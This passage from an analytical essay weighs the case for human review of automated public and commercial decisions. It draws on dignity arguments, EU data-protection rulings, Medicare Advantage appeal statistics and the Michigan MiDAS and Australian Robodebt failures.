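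Huq also doubts that the law recognises a bare right to take part in decisions about oneself. Legislatures change people's rights without hearing from each person affected. The constitutional right to counsel, in his reading, mostly protects a defendant's choice of who will speak for him. These examples show that the right has limits, but an order to stop one family's benefit singles that family out in a way that a statute does not. Huq admits in a footnote that he may have no complete response to someone who believes that a state's legitimacy depends on personal participation.

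His example from Flint, Michigan, shows how preferring human decisions can do harm. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found defective pipes far less often. The dignity argument does not require defending this choice, because a pipe is much closer to Waldron's dilapidated house than to a defendant.

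Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. People could enforce this right in court, and it would take account of due process, privacy and equality. He would still keep machines out of decisions that involve morally charged judgements. He treats predictions made for bail and sentencing as suitable for machines, but a judge who passes sentence also decides what somebody deserves. Defenders of role-reversibility could argue that this decision falls under Huq's exception and needs a fellow citizen.

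Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist on a human most strongly where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields. This is puzzling if the human is there to improve accuracy, but it makes sense if the human is there to show respect, because it is worse to take someone's liberty disrespectfully than to issue a parking fine disrespectfully. But any extra errors that come with human decisions also do more harm when the stakes are high. Suppose that giving 1,000 defendants a human decision meant jailing 20 more people who would have caused no trouble. Those 20 could say that the court had wronged them too, and nothing in the three versions determines how many such errors are acceptable.

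Adam-Prassl (2026) now shares Huq's conclusion. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, he examines the motives behind Article 22 of the GDPR, including dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He would still involve people before, after and above the automated process, but to foster human agency rather than to guarantee a human decision in every case.

### The official who only appears to decide

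Each version of the dignity argument calls for a person who really judges. A reviewer who approves whatever the software recommends may only appear to judge. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser 2019) distinguishes whether a human has real influence over a decision from whether a human appears to have it, which gives four combinations.

| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
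|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to decide** | Manifest humanity: a traditional trial | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk who cannot depart from the system's answer |
| **The process appears automated** | Faux automation: supposedly automatic content moderation that hidden staff carry out | Full automation: routine enforcement that everyone knows to be automatic |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that survives from an older technology after losing its function, such as the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. In skeuomorphic humanity, the leftover feature is a person. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a driver who wants to register a car but has only a digital insurance card. The clerk tells him the office accepts only paper and makes no exceptions. Because she is human, he supposes that a good argument or an emotional appeal might move her, but she has no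 authority to bend the rule. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this use of a human a "bait-and-switch", which soothes people without offering them recourse.

The driver would have lost less at an openly automatic kiosk, where he would have known that pleading was useless and could have saved his effort for somebody with the power to change the rule. The same is true, with more at stake, of a man who tells an official about an illness to explain a missed appointment, when she will sign whatever the software recommends. Open automation would also have denied him a hearing, but the official's presence leads him to believe he is getting one and to disclose something private as a result. Deceiving him is a second failure of respect, in addition to not listening. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues add that hidden automation also harms the public, which cannot properly debate whether to automate a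 type of decision if it cannot see that an agency has already done so.

A rubber stamp satisfies none of the three versions. Waldron's account requires somebody to attend to the person's view and answer it, and an official who only signs does neither. Role-reversibility fails because the official who could stand in the defendant's place is not the one who judged him. On the European view, the agency has still processed the person as data and only added a name. European data protection authorities took a similar position in 2018 guidance, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues quote. Under that guidance, an organisation cannot escape the rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", and whoever oversees a decision must have the authority and competence to change it.

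Token human review still persists. Verfassungsblog (2025) warned that the safeguards in several EU laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act, often risk giving the appearance of oversight without the substance. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some organisations have somebody look at an automated decision for three to five seconds so that they can say a human decided and avoid legal and human rights requirements (openparliament.ca).

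A plan in Nevada is harder to classify. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that would read the transcript and evidence from an unemployment benefit hearing and draft a ruling. A human referee would sign or revise the draft, and the ruling process would take five minutes instead of three hours. The claimant gets a hearing, and the draft may well answer his arguments. Five minutes might be enough for a referee who conducted the hearing and remembers it, but not for anyone else to read a long transcript. The state would also investigate each discrepancy between the referee and the tool, which could expose faults in the software but also gives a busy referee a reason to sign the draft rather than revise it.

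Brennan-Marquez and colleagues allow that a person without power over a decision can sometimes serve dignity. Many people think that a patient should learn from a human that he is dying, and in 2019 a family was angry that a hospital had a doctor deliver such news by video on a robot's screen. But a doctor who breaks bad news does not pretend that she could change the diagnosis. An agency could likewise employ someone to explain an automated refusal kindly, as long as she told the claimant that she could not alter it. That would be decent, but it would not be review, and no agency should count it towards a review mandate.

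### Feeling respected and being respected

Defenders often support the dignity argument with evidence about how people feel. For the 2018 paper *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, Binns and colleagues ran three experiments in which participants judged hypothetical automated decisions, such as a refused loan, accompanied by different styles of explanation. Some participants objected to the indignity of the process as well as to its arbitrariness. Huq quotes the researchers' report that "the very idea" of an algorithm making an important decision from past data seemed unfair to some people. The style of explanation made a difference mainly when participants could compare several styles.

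Some research also suggests that people consider human judges fairer than AI judges, which Lat calls the "human-AI fairness gap" in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia measured this gap in two experiments for *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). It shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret. The participants' preference for human judges also seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the litigant had been able to speak. This poses a problem for the dignity argument, because it suggests that much of the public's attachment to human judges would fade if machines proved more accurate.

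Huq mentions a 2018 survey by the consultancy Accenture in which most patients preferred treatment by a doctor in person to virtual care. But virtual care often involves a doctor too, so the result is weak evidence about who should make the decision.

Even a perfect survey could not establish that a decision respected someone. Some lifts and pedestrian crossings have buttons that do nothing except make people feel in control, and an agency could raise satisfaction in the same way by hiring sympathetic reviewers with no power. Claimants who didn't know the reviewers were powerless might report that the agency had treated them with great respect. A claimant whom an official has heard patiently and answered fully may still leave furious because he lost. Waldron's argument depends on whether somebody actually listened, though feelings matter more to the European version, in which the insult depends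 partly on what people take automated judgement to mean.

People's feelings still bear on the false-assurance critique, because a mandate cannot reassure people who give it no weight. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita and colleagues had 267 participants consider automated loan decisions, varying whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the result. The process seemed fairer to participants when it included a way to contest the decision, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight had the same effect.

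## Contesting a decision before a person who can change it

Participants in Yurrita and colleagues' loan experiment valued having a way to contest a decision, and there are practical reasons to value it. Suppose a benefits agency's software stops a man's payments because it has credited him with the wages of someone with the same name. An officer who checks 80 stopped claims a day sees too much income in the file and moves on. The man knows at once that he never worked for that employer. If he can tell an official this and send her a letter from the firm, she only has to judge whether he is right instead of finding the mistake herself.

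A person who contests a decision therefore does much of the reviewer's work. He picks his own case out of thousands, supplies facts the software lacked, and argues against its output. In many of the experiments that count against human review, participants had a harder task. Green and Chen's participants had to judge a risk score using little more than the five facts behind it, and nobody told them where it might have gone wrong. An objector brings independent evidence, as the callers and county records did in Allegheny, and has a strong motive to find it.

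Contestation can correct only some errors, because people challenge decisions that go against them. Hardly anyone appeals when they are paid money they aren't owed, and a child left in a dangerous home because of a low risk score is in no position to object. Objectors also know their own circumstances much better than they know the model. They can show that wages recorded as theirs are not theirs, but they are unlikely to discover that the software marks down everyone in their postcode.

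### When Article 22 applies

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22(2) allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that include at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Britain has since replaced its version of the article, and the European Commission has proposed changes to the original.

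When a statute allows a computer to stop someone's benefit, that person cannot rely on Article 22(3) of the GDPR, because Article 22(2) leaves it to the statute to set its own "suitable measures". Recital 71, in the GDPR's preamble, lists human intervention, an explanation and a chance to challenge the result among the safeguards for every such decision. But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and does not create a right by itself.

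The leading case on what counts as a decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Lawyers call it SCHUFA, after the German company that scored how likely people were to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case recognized that the lender did not have the withheld information either, so she had nobody to ask.

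The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* adds that the Court treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can infringe it even if nobody objects. The Court left open whether German law authorised the scoring. When it ruled, OQ had been pursuing her complaint for more than five years.

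The ruling partly closes the loophole that Green describes, in which an organisation escapes the rules by adding a token human. A score still falls under Article 22 if the loan officer who makes the final decision nearly always follows it. A scoring company that wants to stay outside the article now has a reason to prefer customers whose staff actually depart from its scores. But "draws strongly" is a vague test, and because the case concerned two separate firms, it is less certain how far the ruling applies to an agency whose staff consult the agency's own software.

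### From notice to remedy

To contest a decision, a person must first know about it. The man with the wrong wages will notice when his payments stop, but he may not learn that software stopped them. Other people never find out that a decision was made, such as when a program rejects a job application before any employer reads it. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions that Article 22 covers, but this is little help to someone who doesn't know which organisation to ask.

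He then needs reasons, because he cannot correct a fact until he knows that the agency used it. Getting them can take years. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though her credit score was good. According to a CJEU press release, an Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". She had to go to court again to enforce that decision. In February 2022 the second court asked the CJEU what the company had to do, and the CJEU answered three years later in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*.

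The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The company does not have to disclose the algorithm. If it claims a trade secret, a court or regulator can examine the material in private, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. CK could have done little with a formula. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is more useful for an objection because it shows her which facts are worth checking. According to the heading of the CJEU's German press release, *Automatisierte Bonitätsbeurteilung* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand the decision and contest it.

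Article 86 of the EU's AI Act should help some people whom the GDPR's Article 22 leaves out, since it also covers decisions that a human bases on software's output. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not entitle them to a new decision. The right to an explanation covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and welfare eligibility, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

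Article 86's start date is unclear. It was originally 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law took effect that postponed the Act's high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for uses like these, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may already formally apply. But it depends on the rules that define a high-risk system, which appear to be among the postponed ones, so claimants may not be able to use it until December 2027.

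Once the man has been given reasons for the decision, he must object to it. He may have a few weeks, a form he finds hard to follow, and evidence he has to get from a firm that has never heard of him. If he misses the deadline, a strong case won't help him.

The reviewer should consider the case afresh, reading the man's letter before she sees the software's output so that she already has a question to answer. If she starts with the software's conclusion and looks for something wrong with it, she is likely to defer to it. It also helps if she took no part in the original decision and does not work for the person who did.

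The reviewer needs the authority to decide. SCHUFA referred OQ to its customers for the decision, and a lender could then refer OQ back to SCHUFA for the score. A reviewer who can only confirm that the software ran correctly leaves the decision unchanged. The reviewer should also answer the objector's argument in writing, because the objector may need those reasons to take the case to court.

Finally, the agency has to provide a remedy. If it restores the man's payments but leaves the other person's wages on his record, the software will stop the payments again. He may also need back payments and compensation for the rent he missed. Even a complete remedy for him would not fix the faulty name-matching for everyone else.

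### The case for a right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the law should guarantee a process of this kind. They observe that American proposals to regulate AI rely mostly on system-wide measures, such as audits and impact assessments. They want to add an individual right, modelled on due process, that would also cover decisions by private companies. They consider the ability to challenge a significant decision a core principle of the rule of law. An audit can't replace that ability, because software that is right 98 per cent of the time might pass easily, and the people affected by its errors would still need a way to contest them.

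Kaminski and Urban recognize that a right to contest may not work. They warn that decisions made by opaque software are hard to challenge, that challenges may reduce the savings from automation, and that reviewers who trust a machine too much may be biased against people who challenge it. They also complain that regulators have given no meaningful guidance on what the GDPR's right to contest involves. To find out what such a right could look like, they distinguish four archetypes and study four existing systems.

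| System | How a challenge works | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person asks for human intervention, gives a point of view and contests the decision; the article sets no detailed procedure | The article does not require the organisation to suspend the decision |
| US copyright takedowns | A copyright holder notifies a platform, which removes the material; the person who posted it can send a counter-notice | The material usually stays offline for at least ten working days after the counter-notice |
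| US credit card disputes | The cardholder writes within 60 days of the bill, and the card company must investigate and reply by a fixed deadline | The cardholder may withhold the disputed sum |
| EU "right to be forgotten" | A person asks a search engine to remove links from results for their name, and the company weighs privacy against the public interest | The links usually stay until the company decides |

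These systems differ in how precisely the law sets out the procedure and the standard for deciding who should win. American law lists what counts as a billing error, so a card company's staff can settle most disputes by checking records against the list. That approach would suit the man with the wrong wages much better than it would suit a rejected job applicant, because no list can settle whether she would have been good at the job. A legislature that creates a right to contest therefore has to decide which kind of dispute it expects, and Article 22(3) leaves this open.

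In all four systems, a private company makes the first decision on the challenge. This is fast and cheap, but the company may have a stake in the answer. A card company wants to be paid, and a platform risks liability if it ignores a valid copyright notice. The right to contest is much weaker if the objector cannot then take the dispute to a court or another independent body.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

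American health insurance has unusually detailed figures on how often people contest decisions and win. Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that the US government pays to insure mainly older people, require the insurer's approval before some kinds of treatment. This process is called prior authorization, and insurers have begun to use AI in reviewing requests. The figures do not separate decisions that involved AI from the rest, so they are evidence about contesting decisions in a mass system but do not measure any particular algorithm's error rate.

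In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the health policy organisation KFF reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7 per cent) in 2024, the most recent year with figures for both appeals and results. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those. By these figures, appeals reversed about 380,000 denials at least in part, while roughly 3.6 million went unchallenged.

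Newer data cover the results of appeals but not their number. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed denials in 2025. That figure covers only six insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't necessarily mean that appeals became less successful.

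The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) looked more closely at care after a hospital stay. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers skilled nursing facilities, and a companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers long-term care hospitals and rehabilitation hospitals. The table gives June 2024 results for 19 insurers, mostly as summarised in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The right-hand column is the product of the two columns before it.

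| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

The nursing figures look the worst for insurers, and HHS OIG concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care. But appeals reversed a similar share of all denials for each of the three types of care. If each reversal corrected a mistake, at least 17 per cent of the nursing denials were wrong. The share could be as high as 99 per cent, because nobody appealed 82 per cent of the denials and the figures don't show how many of those were wrong.

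### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People are more likely to appeal a denial if they have a strong case, so reversals will usually be more common among appeals than mistakes are among all denials. Suppose an agency denies 1,000 claims, 200 of them wrongly. People appeal 10 per cent of the wrong denials and 2 per cent of the right ones, which makes 20 deserving appeals and 16 undeserving ones. If the reviewer decides every appeal correctly, she reverses 20 of 36, or 56 per cent. The error rate among all denials is 20 per cent, and the 180 wrong denials that no one appealed remain in place.

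More generally, let e be the share of denials that are wrong, p the share of wrong denials that people appeal, and q the share of right denials that they appeal. With a perfect reviewer, the reversal rate is:

reversal rate = e·p / (e·p + (1 − e)·q)

If reviewers make no mistakes, the reversal rate on appeal equals the share of all denials that are wrong only when people appeal right and wrong denials equally often. Even a perfect reviewer can correct only the wrong denials that people appeal. A 56 per cent reversal rate therefore doesn't prove a critic's claim that most denials are wrong, or an agency's claim that its appeals work.

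In an earlier study, the inspector general's office randomly selected 250 prior authorization denials by 15 large insurers from a week in June 2019 and had physicians examine the medical records, according to Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage OIG report finds improper denials*. O'Reilly's *How Medicare Advantage plans wrongly deny prior auth requests* reports that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Yet KFF found that insurers overturned more than 80 per cent of appealed denials that year.

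Selection may not explain the whole difference. In 2019 people appealed 7.5 per cent of denials, so appeals reversed about 6 per cent of all denials. If all those reversals corrected errors of the kind the physicians found, and the 15 insurers were typical, people must have appealed nearly half of the wrong denials and fewer than 2 per cent of the right ones. Doctors know the coverage rules and may be able to sort cases that well, but some reversals probably had other causes. KFF notes that a first request may have lacked the necessary documents. The denial may then have been right on the evidence the insurer had, and the appeal succeeded by adding to it. Some reversals in Michigan's unemployment cases also depended on new information.

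Insurers may also have their own reasons to grant appeals. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF notes that losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may concede them more readily. Success rates for rehabilitation appeals ranged from 14 to 86 per cent across insurers. This range could reflect differences in the original denials, in which patients appealed, or in how readily each insurer conceded.

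### Whether the burden falls on the wrong people

The Medicare figures support Green's objection that review on request burdens people who have already suffered the decision and often lack the means or knowledge to ask. Almost nine in ten denials went unchallenged, even though Medicare patients often have a doctor who knows the system and can appeal for them, while someone whose benefit has stopped may have no one to do so. The people least able to object may also have the most errors in their records, in which case those who most need contestation would benefit least from it.

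The share of people who object also depends on more than the people themselves. In 2024 people appealed 1.6 per cent of denials at the insurer Kaiser and 19.9 per cent at CVS. The two are not closely comparable because Kaiser runs its own hospitals, but patients' knowledge alone is unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference. Agencies can make objecting easier by giving reasons that name the decisive facts, accepting objections by telephone and paying for independent advisers. In the example, if these measures raised the share of wrong denials that people appealed from 10 to 40 per cent, a perfect reviewer would correct 80 errors instead of 20.

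Letting people object together would also lighten the burden. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights to contest AI systems. A claimants' organisation could challenge the faulty name-matching directly, on behalf of people who don't know it has affected them. Because this would challenge the software rather than one person's result, it is closer to the institutional oversight that Green prefers than to individual review.

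Green also argues that remedies can come too late to prevent the harm. Patients who appealed a refusal of nursing care typically waited six days for a decision, and 17 per cent waited ten days or more, according to *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, from AHCA/NCAL, the nursing-home industry's trade association. These waits are short by legal standards but long for a patient who is ready to leave the hospital.

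His more fundamental objection is that the reviewer is unlikely to decide well even when somebody does ask. Much of his evidence comes from reviewers who had no objector to help them, such as participants adjusting a risk score or police officers judging a face match, so it does not show how well people judge a specific complaint that comes with documents. The defence lacks this evidence too. It would need a study that took decisions already known to be right or wrong and gave some reviewers the affected person's objection and others only the file. The Medicare reversals cannot settle the question because they do not show which results were correct.

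Appeals can also give false assurance. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a fixed amount for each patient, so they may profit from denying care. In the example, an insurer could promptly concede all 20 deserving appeals, cite them as evidence that its process is fair, and still keep the money from the other 180 wrong denials.

Appeals can expose this behaviour as well as hide it, if someone outside the organisation collects the results. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors. HHS OIG found that insurers overturned 97 per cent of appealed nursing denials by the contractor naviHealth, which had processed half of all the requests. OIG urged the agency that runs Medicare to correct any breakdowns in the initial reviews behind the high overturn rate, but the agency did not explicitly agree to do so. Individual appeals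 produced this evidence, but a regulator needs the power and the will to act on it. The case supports Kaminski and Urban's view that an individual right should accompany system-wide regulation.

### Automatic referral and suspension

If few people object, an agency could send every adverse decision to a reviewer automatically. In the example, a reviewer with a catch rate of 40 per cent and a false-override rate of 3 per cent would correct 80 of the 200 wrong denials and wrongly reverse 24 of the right ones. She would remove a net 56 errors in 1,000 reviews, or one for about every 18 reviews. If she instead saw only the 36 appeals, and granted 16 of the 20 deserving ones and 4 of the others, she would remove a net 12 errors, or one for every three reviews. Reviewing only appeals uses her time far better, but automatic referral also reaches people who would never have objected.

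Referral alone returns the process to routine checking, because the reviewer again has only the file. An agency could keep more of a contest's advantage by telephoning each person before the review, reading out the facts that decided the case and asking whether they are correct. The man with the wrong wages could then explain that he never worked for that employer, without filing a form or meeting a deadline.

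Medicare Advantage uses automatic referral at a later stage. The patient has to appeal once, and if the insurer refuses again, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, HHS OIG has suggested that this encourages insurers to review the first appeal carefully. In 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47 per cent in privately managed Medicaid plans for people on low incomes and 43 per cent in plans from the federal insurance marketplace. Neither of the other two programmes has automatic outside review. The comparison fits the suggestion, but the programmes cover different patients and treatments, and a higher reversal rate could also mean worse initial decisions.

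Suspending a decision while someone contests it answers the complaint that review comes only after the harm. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required welfare agencies to offer a hearing before they cut off a recipient's payments, because someone with no other income may be unable to live, or to prepare a case, while waiting. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court did not require a prior hearing for disability benefits, after weighing the claimant's interest and the risk of error against the burden on the government.

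Suspension gives people a reason to appeal even when the agency was right, because their payments continue during the appeal. Suppose the 1,000 denials in the example are decisions to stop a benefit, and that people now appeal 10 per cent of the right decisions as well as 10 per cent of the wrong ones. The reviewer then has 100 appeals instead of 36, and only 20 of them should succeed. The reversal rate falls from 56 to 20 per cent even though the software has made the same mistakes. The agency also pays 80 people for longer than it should. If it later demands the money back, some of them may face ruinous repayments, as the Dutch parents did.

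Suspending a refusal during an appeal does little for someone waiting for a new benefit or treatment, who has nothing to continue receiving. If an insurer refuses a patient a place in a nursing facility, she stays in hospital during the appeal, however strong her case is. A short deadline would help her more. The law could also require the insurer to pay for the place until it decides the appeal, and to bear that cost even if it wins, which would give it a good reason to decide quickly.

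## What happens when review requirements are dropped

Defenders of review mandates can accept that reviewers often perform badly and still oppose repeal, because a poor reviewer may be better than none. This argument assumes that decisions get worse when nobody checks them. It also assumes that agencies and firms won't pay for review voluntarily, so ending the mandate would in practice end the review.

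The best evidence on the first premise comes from Michigan and Australia, where benefits agencies automated work that their staff had done. Neither government had first repealed a review requirement, so these cases are evidence of the effects of removing reviewers rather than of changing the law.

### Michigan's fraud findings

According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the recession that began in 2008 left Michigan's unemployment agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion by 2010. The state's auditor also found that the agency may have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. Human staff had evidently been making mistakes too, but mostly in the claimants' favour.

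In 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which looked for discrepancies in earnings, hours worked and other information, and issued fraud findings based on them. Claimants then owed the overpayment, interest, and a penalty of two or four times the overpayment, which the state collected from their wages and tax refunds. A lawyer for the claimants told the Associated Press (2017) that the software sent its questions to online accounts that many people no longer had any reason to check, so they never saw the accusations and could not answer them.

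Fraud requires intent, so a discrepancy alone does not prove it. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, the figures did not match, and MiDAS classified the discrepancy as fraud without any human review. It took her a year and a half to clear her name. Someone who compared the two sets of figures might well have guessed the reason in a few minutes.

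In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the software decide alone, and it later re-examined the findings of the previous two years.

| Results published | Who had made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Software alone | About 22,000 | 93% |
| May 2017 (interim) | Software with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (final) | Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
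| August 2017 (final) | Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports the final results. The agency reversed 43,928 of 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a penalty and the claimant had not appealed.

The best-known figure, 93 per cent, comes from the earlier and smaller review. Michigan Public's *State review* reported it when the agency had examined only some of the 53,633 cases the software had flagged. Carr still gives it as the system's error rate, but the final figure for findings by software alone was 85 per cent. It is unclear why the group of software-only findings grew from about 22,000 cases to 40,195. If the original 22,000 all stayed in the group with the same results, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the added cases, so errors were common among those too.

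### What the investigators added

Findings that a person had looked at were about half as likely to be wrong, at 44 per cent against 85 per cent, which seems to support the removal argument strongly. The review included only findings of fraud, so it left out any claimant whom an investigator had already cleared. The 44 per cent is therefore not the share of the software's errors that investigators missed.

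If the investigators' work explained the whole gap, then 85 per cent of the flags they received were wrong, as in the other group. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 44 per cent, they would have had to clear at least 86 per cent of the wrongly flagged people. They would also have had to receive about 84,000 flags and clear about 62,000 of them, which is hard to reconcile with Michigan Public's count of 53,633 flagged cases over the whole period. More likely, the cases that reached an investigator were stronger to begin with.

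The two groups also differed in whether there had been contact with the claimant. The cases with staff involvement had included it, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). If the software decided alone mainly when people failed to respond, the computer-only group would contain many honest people who had never seen the notice. Some of the benefit of staff involvement would then come from reaching the claimant, not from the investigator's judgement of the file. A defender can fairly reply that reaching the claimant is part of a good reviewer's job, but an agency could also reach more people by sending its letters to the correct address.

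Critics of human review can fairly ask why investigators were still wrong so often. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave its reasons in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017), when it had re-examined about half of the cases involving staff. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $2,600 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the other nine weeks. Averaging gives her $200 for every week, so she appears to have hidden $200 in each of the nine weeks for which she claimed.

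An investigator who applied the averaging rule would reach the same false result as the software, however carefully she worked. She might have made the same mistake with a pocket calculator, so it was not a case of automation bias. The rule accounts for about a third of the findings involving staff that the agency had reviewed by then, while all other causes combined account for about 13 per cent. The federal Department of Labor disallowed the practice, which ended it and corrected far more findings than extra vigilance could have.

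Another 15 per cent of the reversals occurred because the agency reached a claimant and learned something new. In 7.5 per cent, the agency had not considered information it received after the original decision. An individual reviewer can correct these errors if she has time to telephone people and permission to reopen a case.

A reversal also did not always mean the claimant was innocent. In the averaging cases, the agency reversed its finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, and employers often did not. Some of those claimants may have hidden their earnings. The 85 and 44 per cent are best understood as the shares of findings the agency could not support, which is still damning when the penalty was up to four times the debt.

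Michigan therefore supports the first premise, but less strongly than the two percentages suggest. Cases like Martin's show that the software made mistakes a person could have caught. The figures do not show how many such mistakes the investigators caught, and the investigators' own errors came mainly from a bad rule the agency had given them.

### The checks that Robodebt removed

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt replaced an existing form of individual human review. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office, and had treated a mismatch only as a reason to look at the file. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the Royal Commission's account of how a compliance officer then investigated. The officer searched the file for relevant information, asked the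 recipient whether the difference had a simple explanation, and, if it had none, required the employer to supply more precise payment records. The department reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of an overpayment.

Under Robodebt, recipients had to go online and explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. If they did not respond or could not explain it, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and calculated a debt from that average. The law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so averaging could produce a debt for someone who had worked for half the year, claimed benefits for the other half and followed every rule. Recipients could also face a 10 per cent penalty.

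People who tried to respond had trouble finding a human to talk to. The department deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off its letters and told compliance officers to direct callers to the website. In trials in 2015, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online process.

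A person reading a file might have noticed some of the errors. For instance, when the system failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it counted the same earnings twice. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there had been no meaningful human intervention in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Commission also called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

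As in Michigan, however, reviewers alone would not have made the averaging rule sound. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the employer's annual figure when a recipient did not reply. Staff could avoid counting an employer twice, but if they followed instructions they still made the unlawful calculation. The old process had protected people because it required officers to obtain better evidence before raising a debt, which the manual version did not.

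The clearest harm from removing reviewers was the number of people affected. When the online scheme expanded in September 2016, the department went from about 1,000 recipients in the last part of its limited release to 20,000 notices a week, as many as there had been manual reviews in a year. If officers had still needed to check each file, this pace would have required about fifty times as many reviews.

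The delay that review causes is a better argument for it than the usual one about catching errors, because it doesn't depend on the officers being good reviewers. Even if officers had approved every averaged debt under Robodebt, the department would have wronged far fewer people in the months before newspapers and welfare groups noticed. Crootof and colleagues list this friction among the roles a human can play. It is valuable when a rule is defective, but only if each check takes real time. A five-second check would hardly have slowed Robodebt. Friction also delays payments when a system works well.

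### An argument that the humans made no difference

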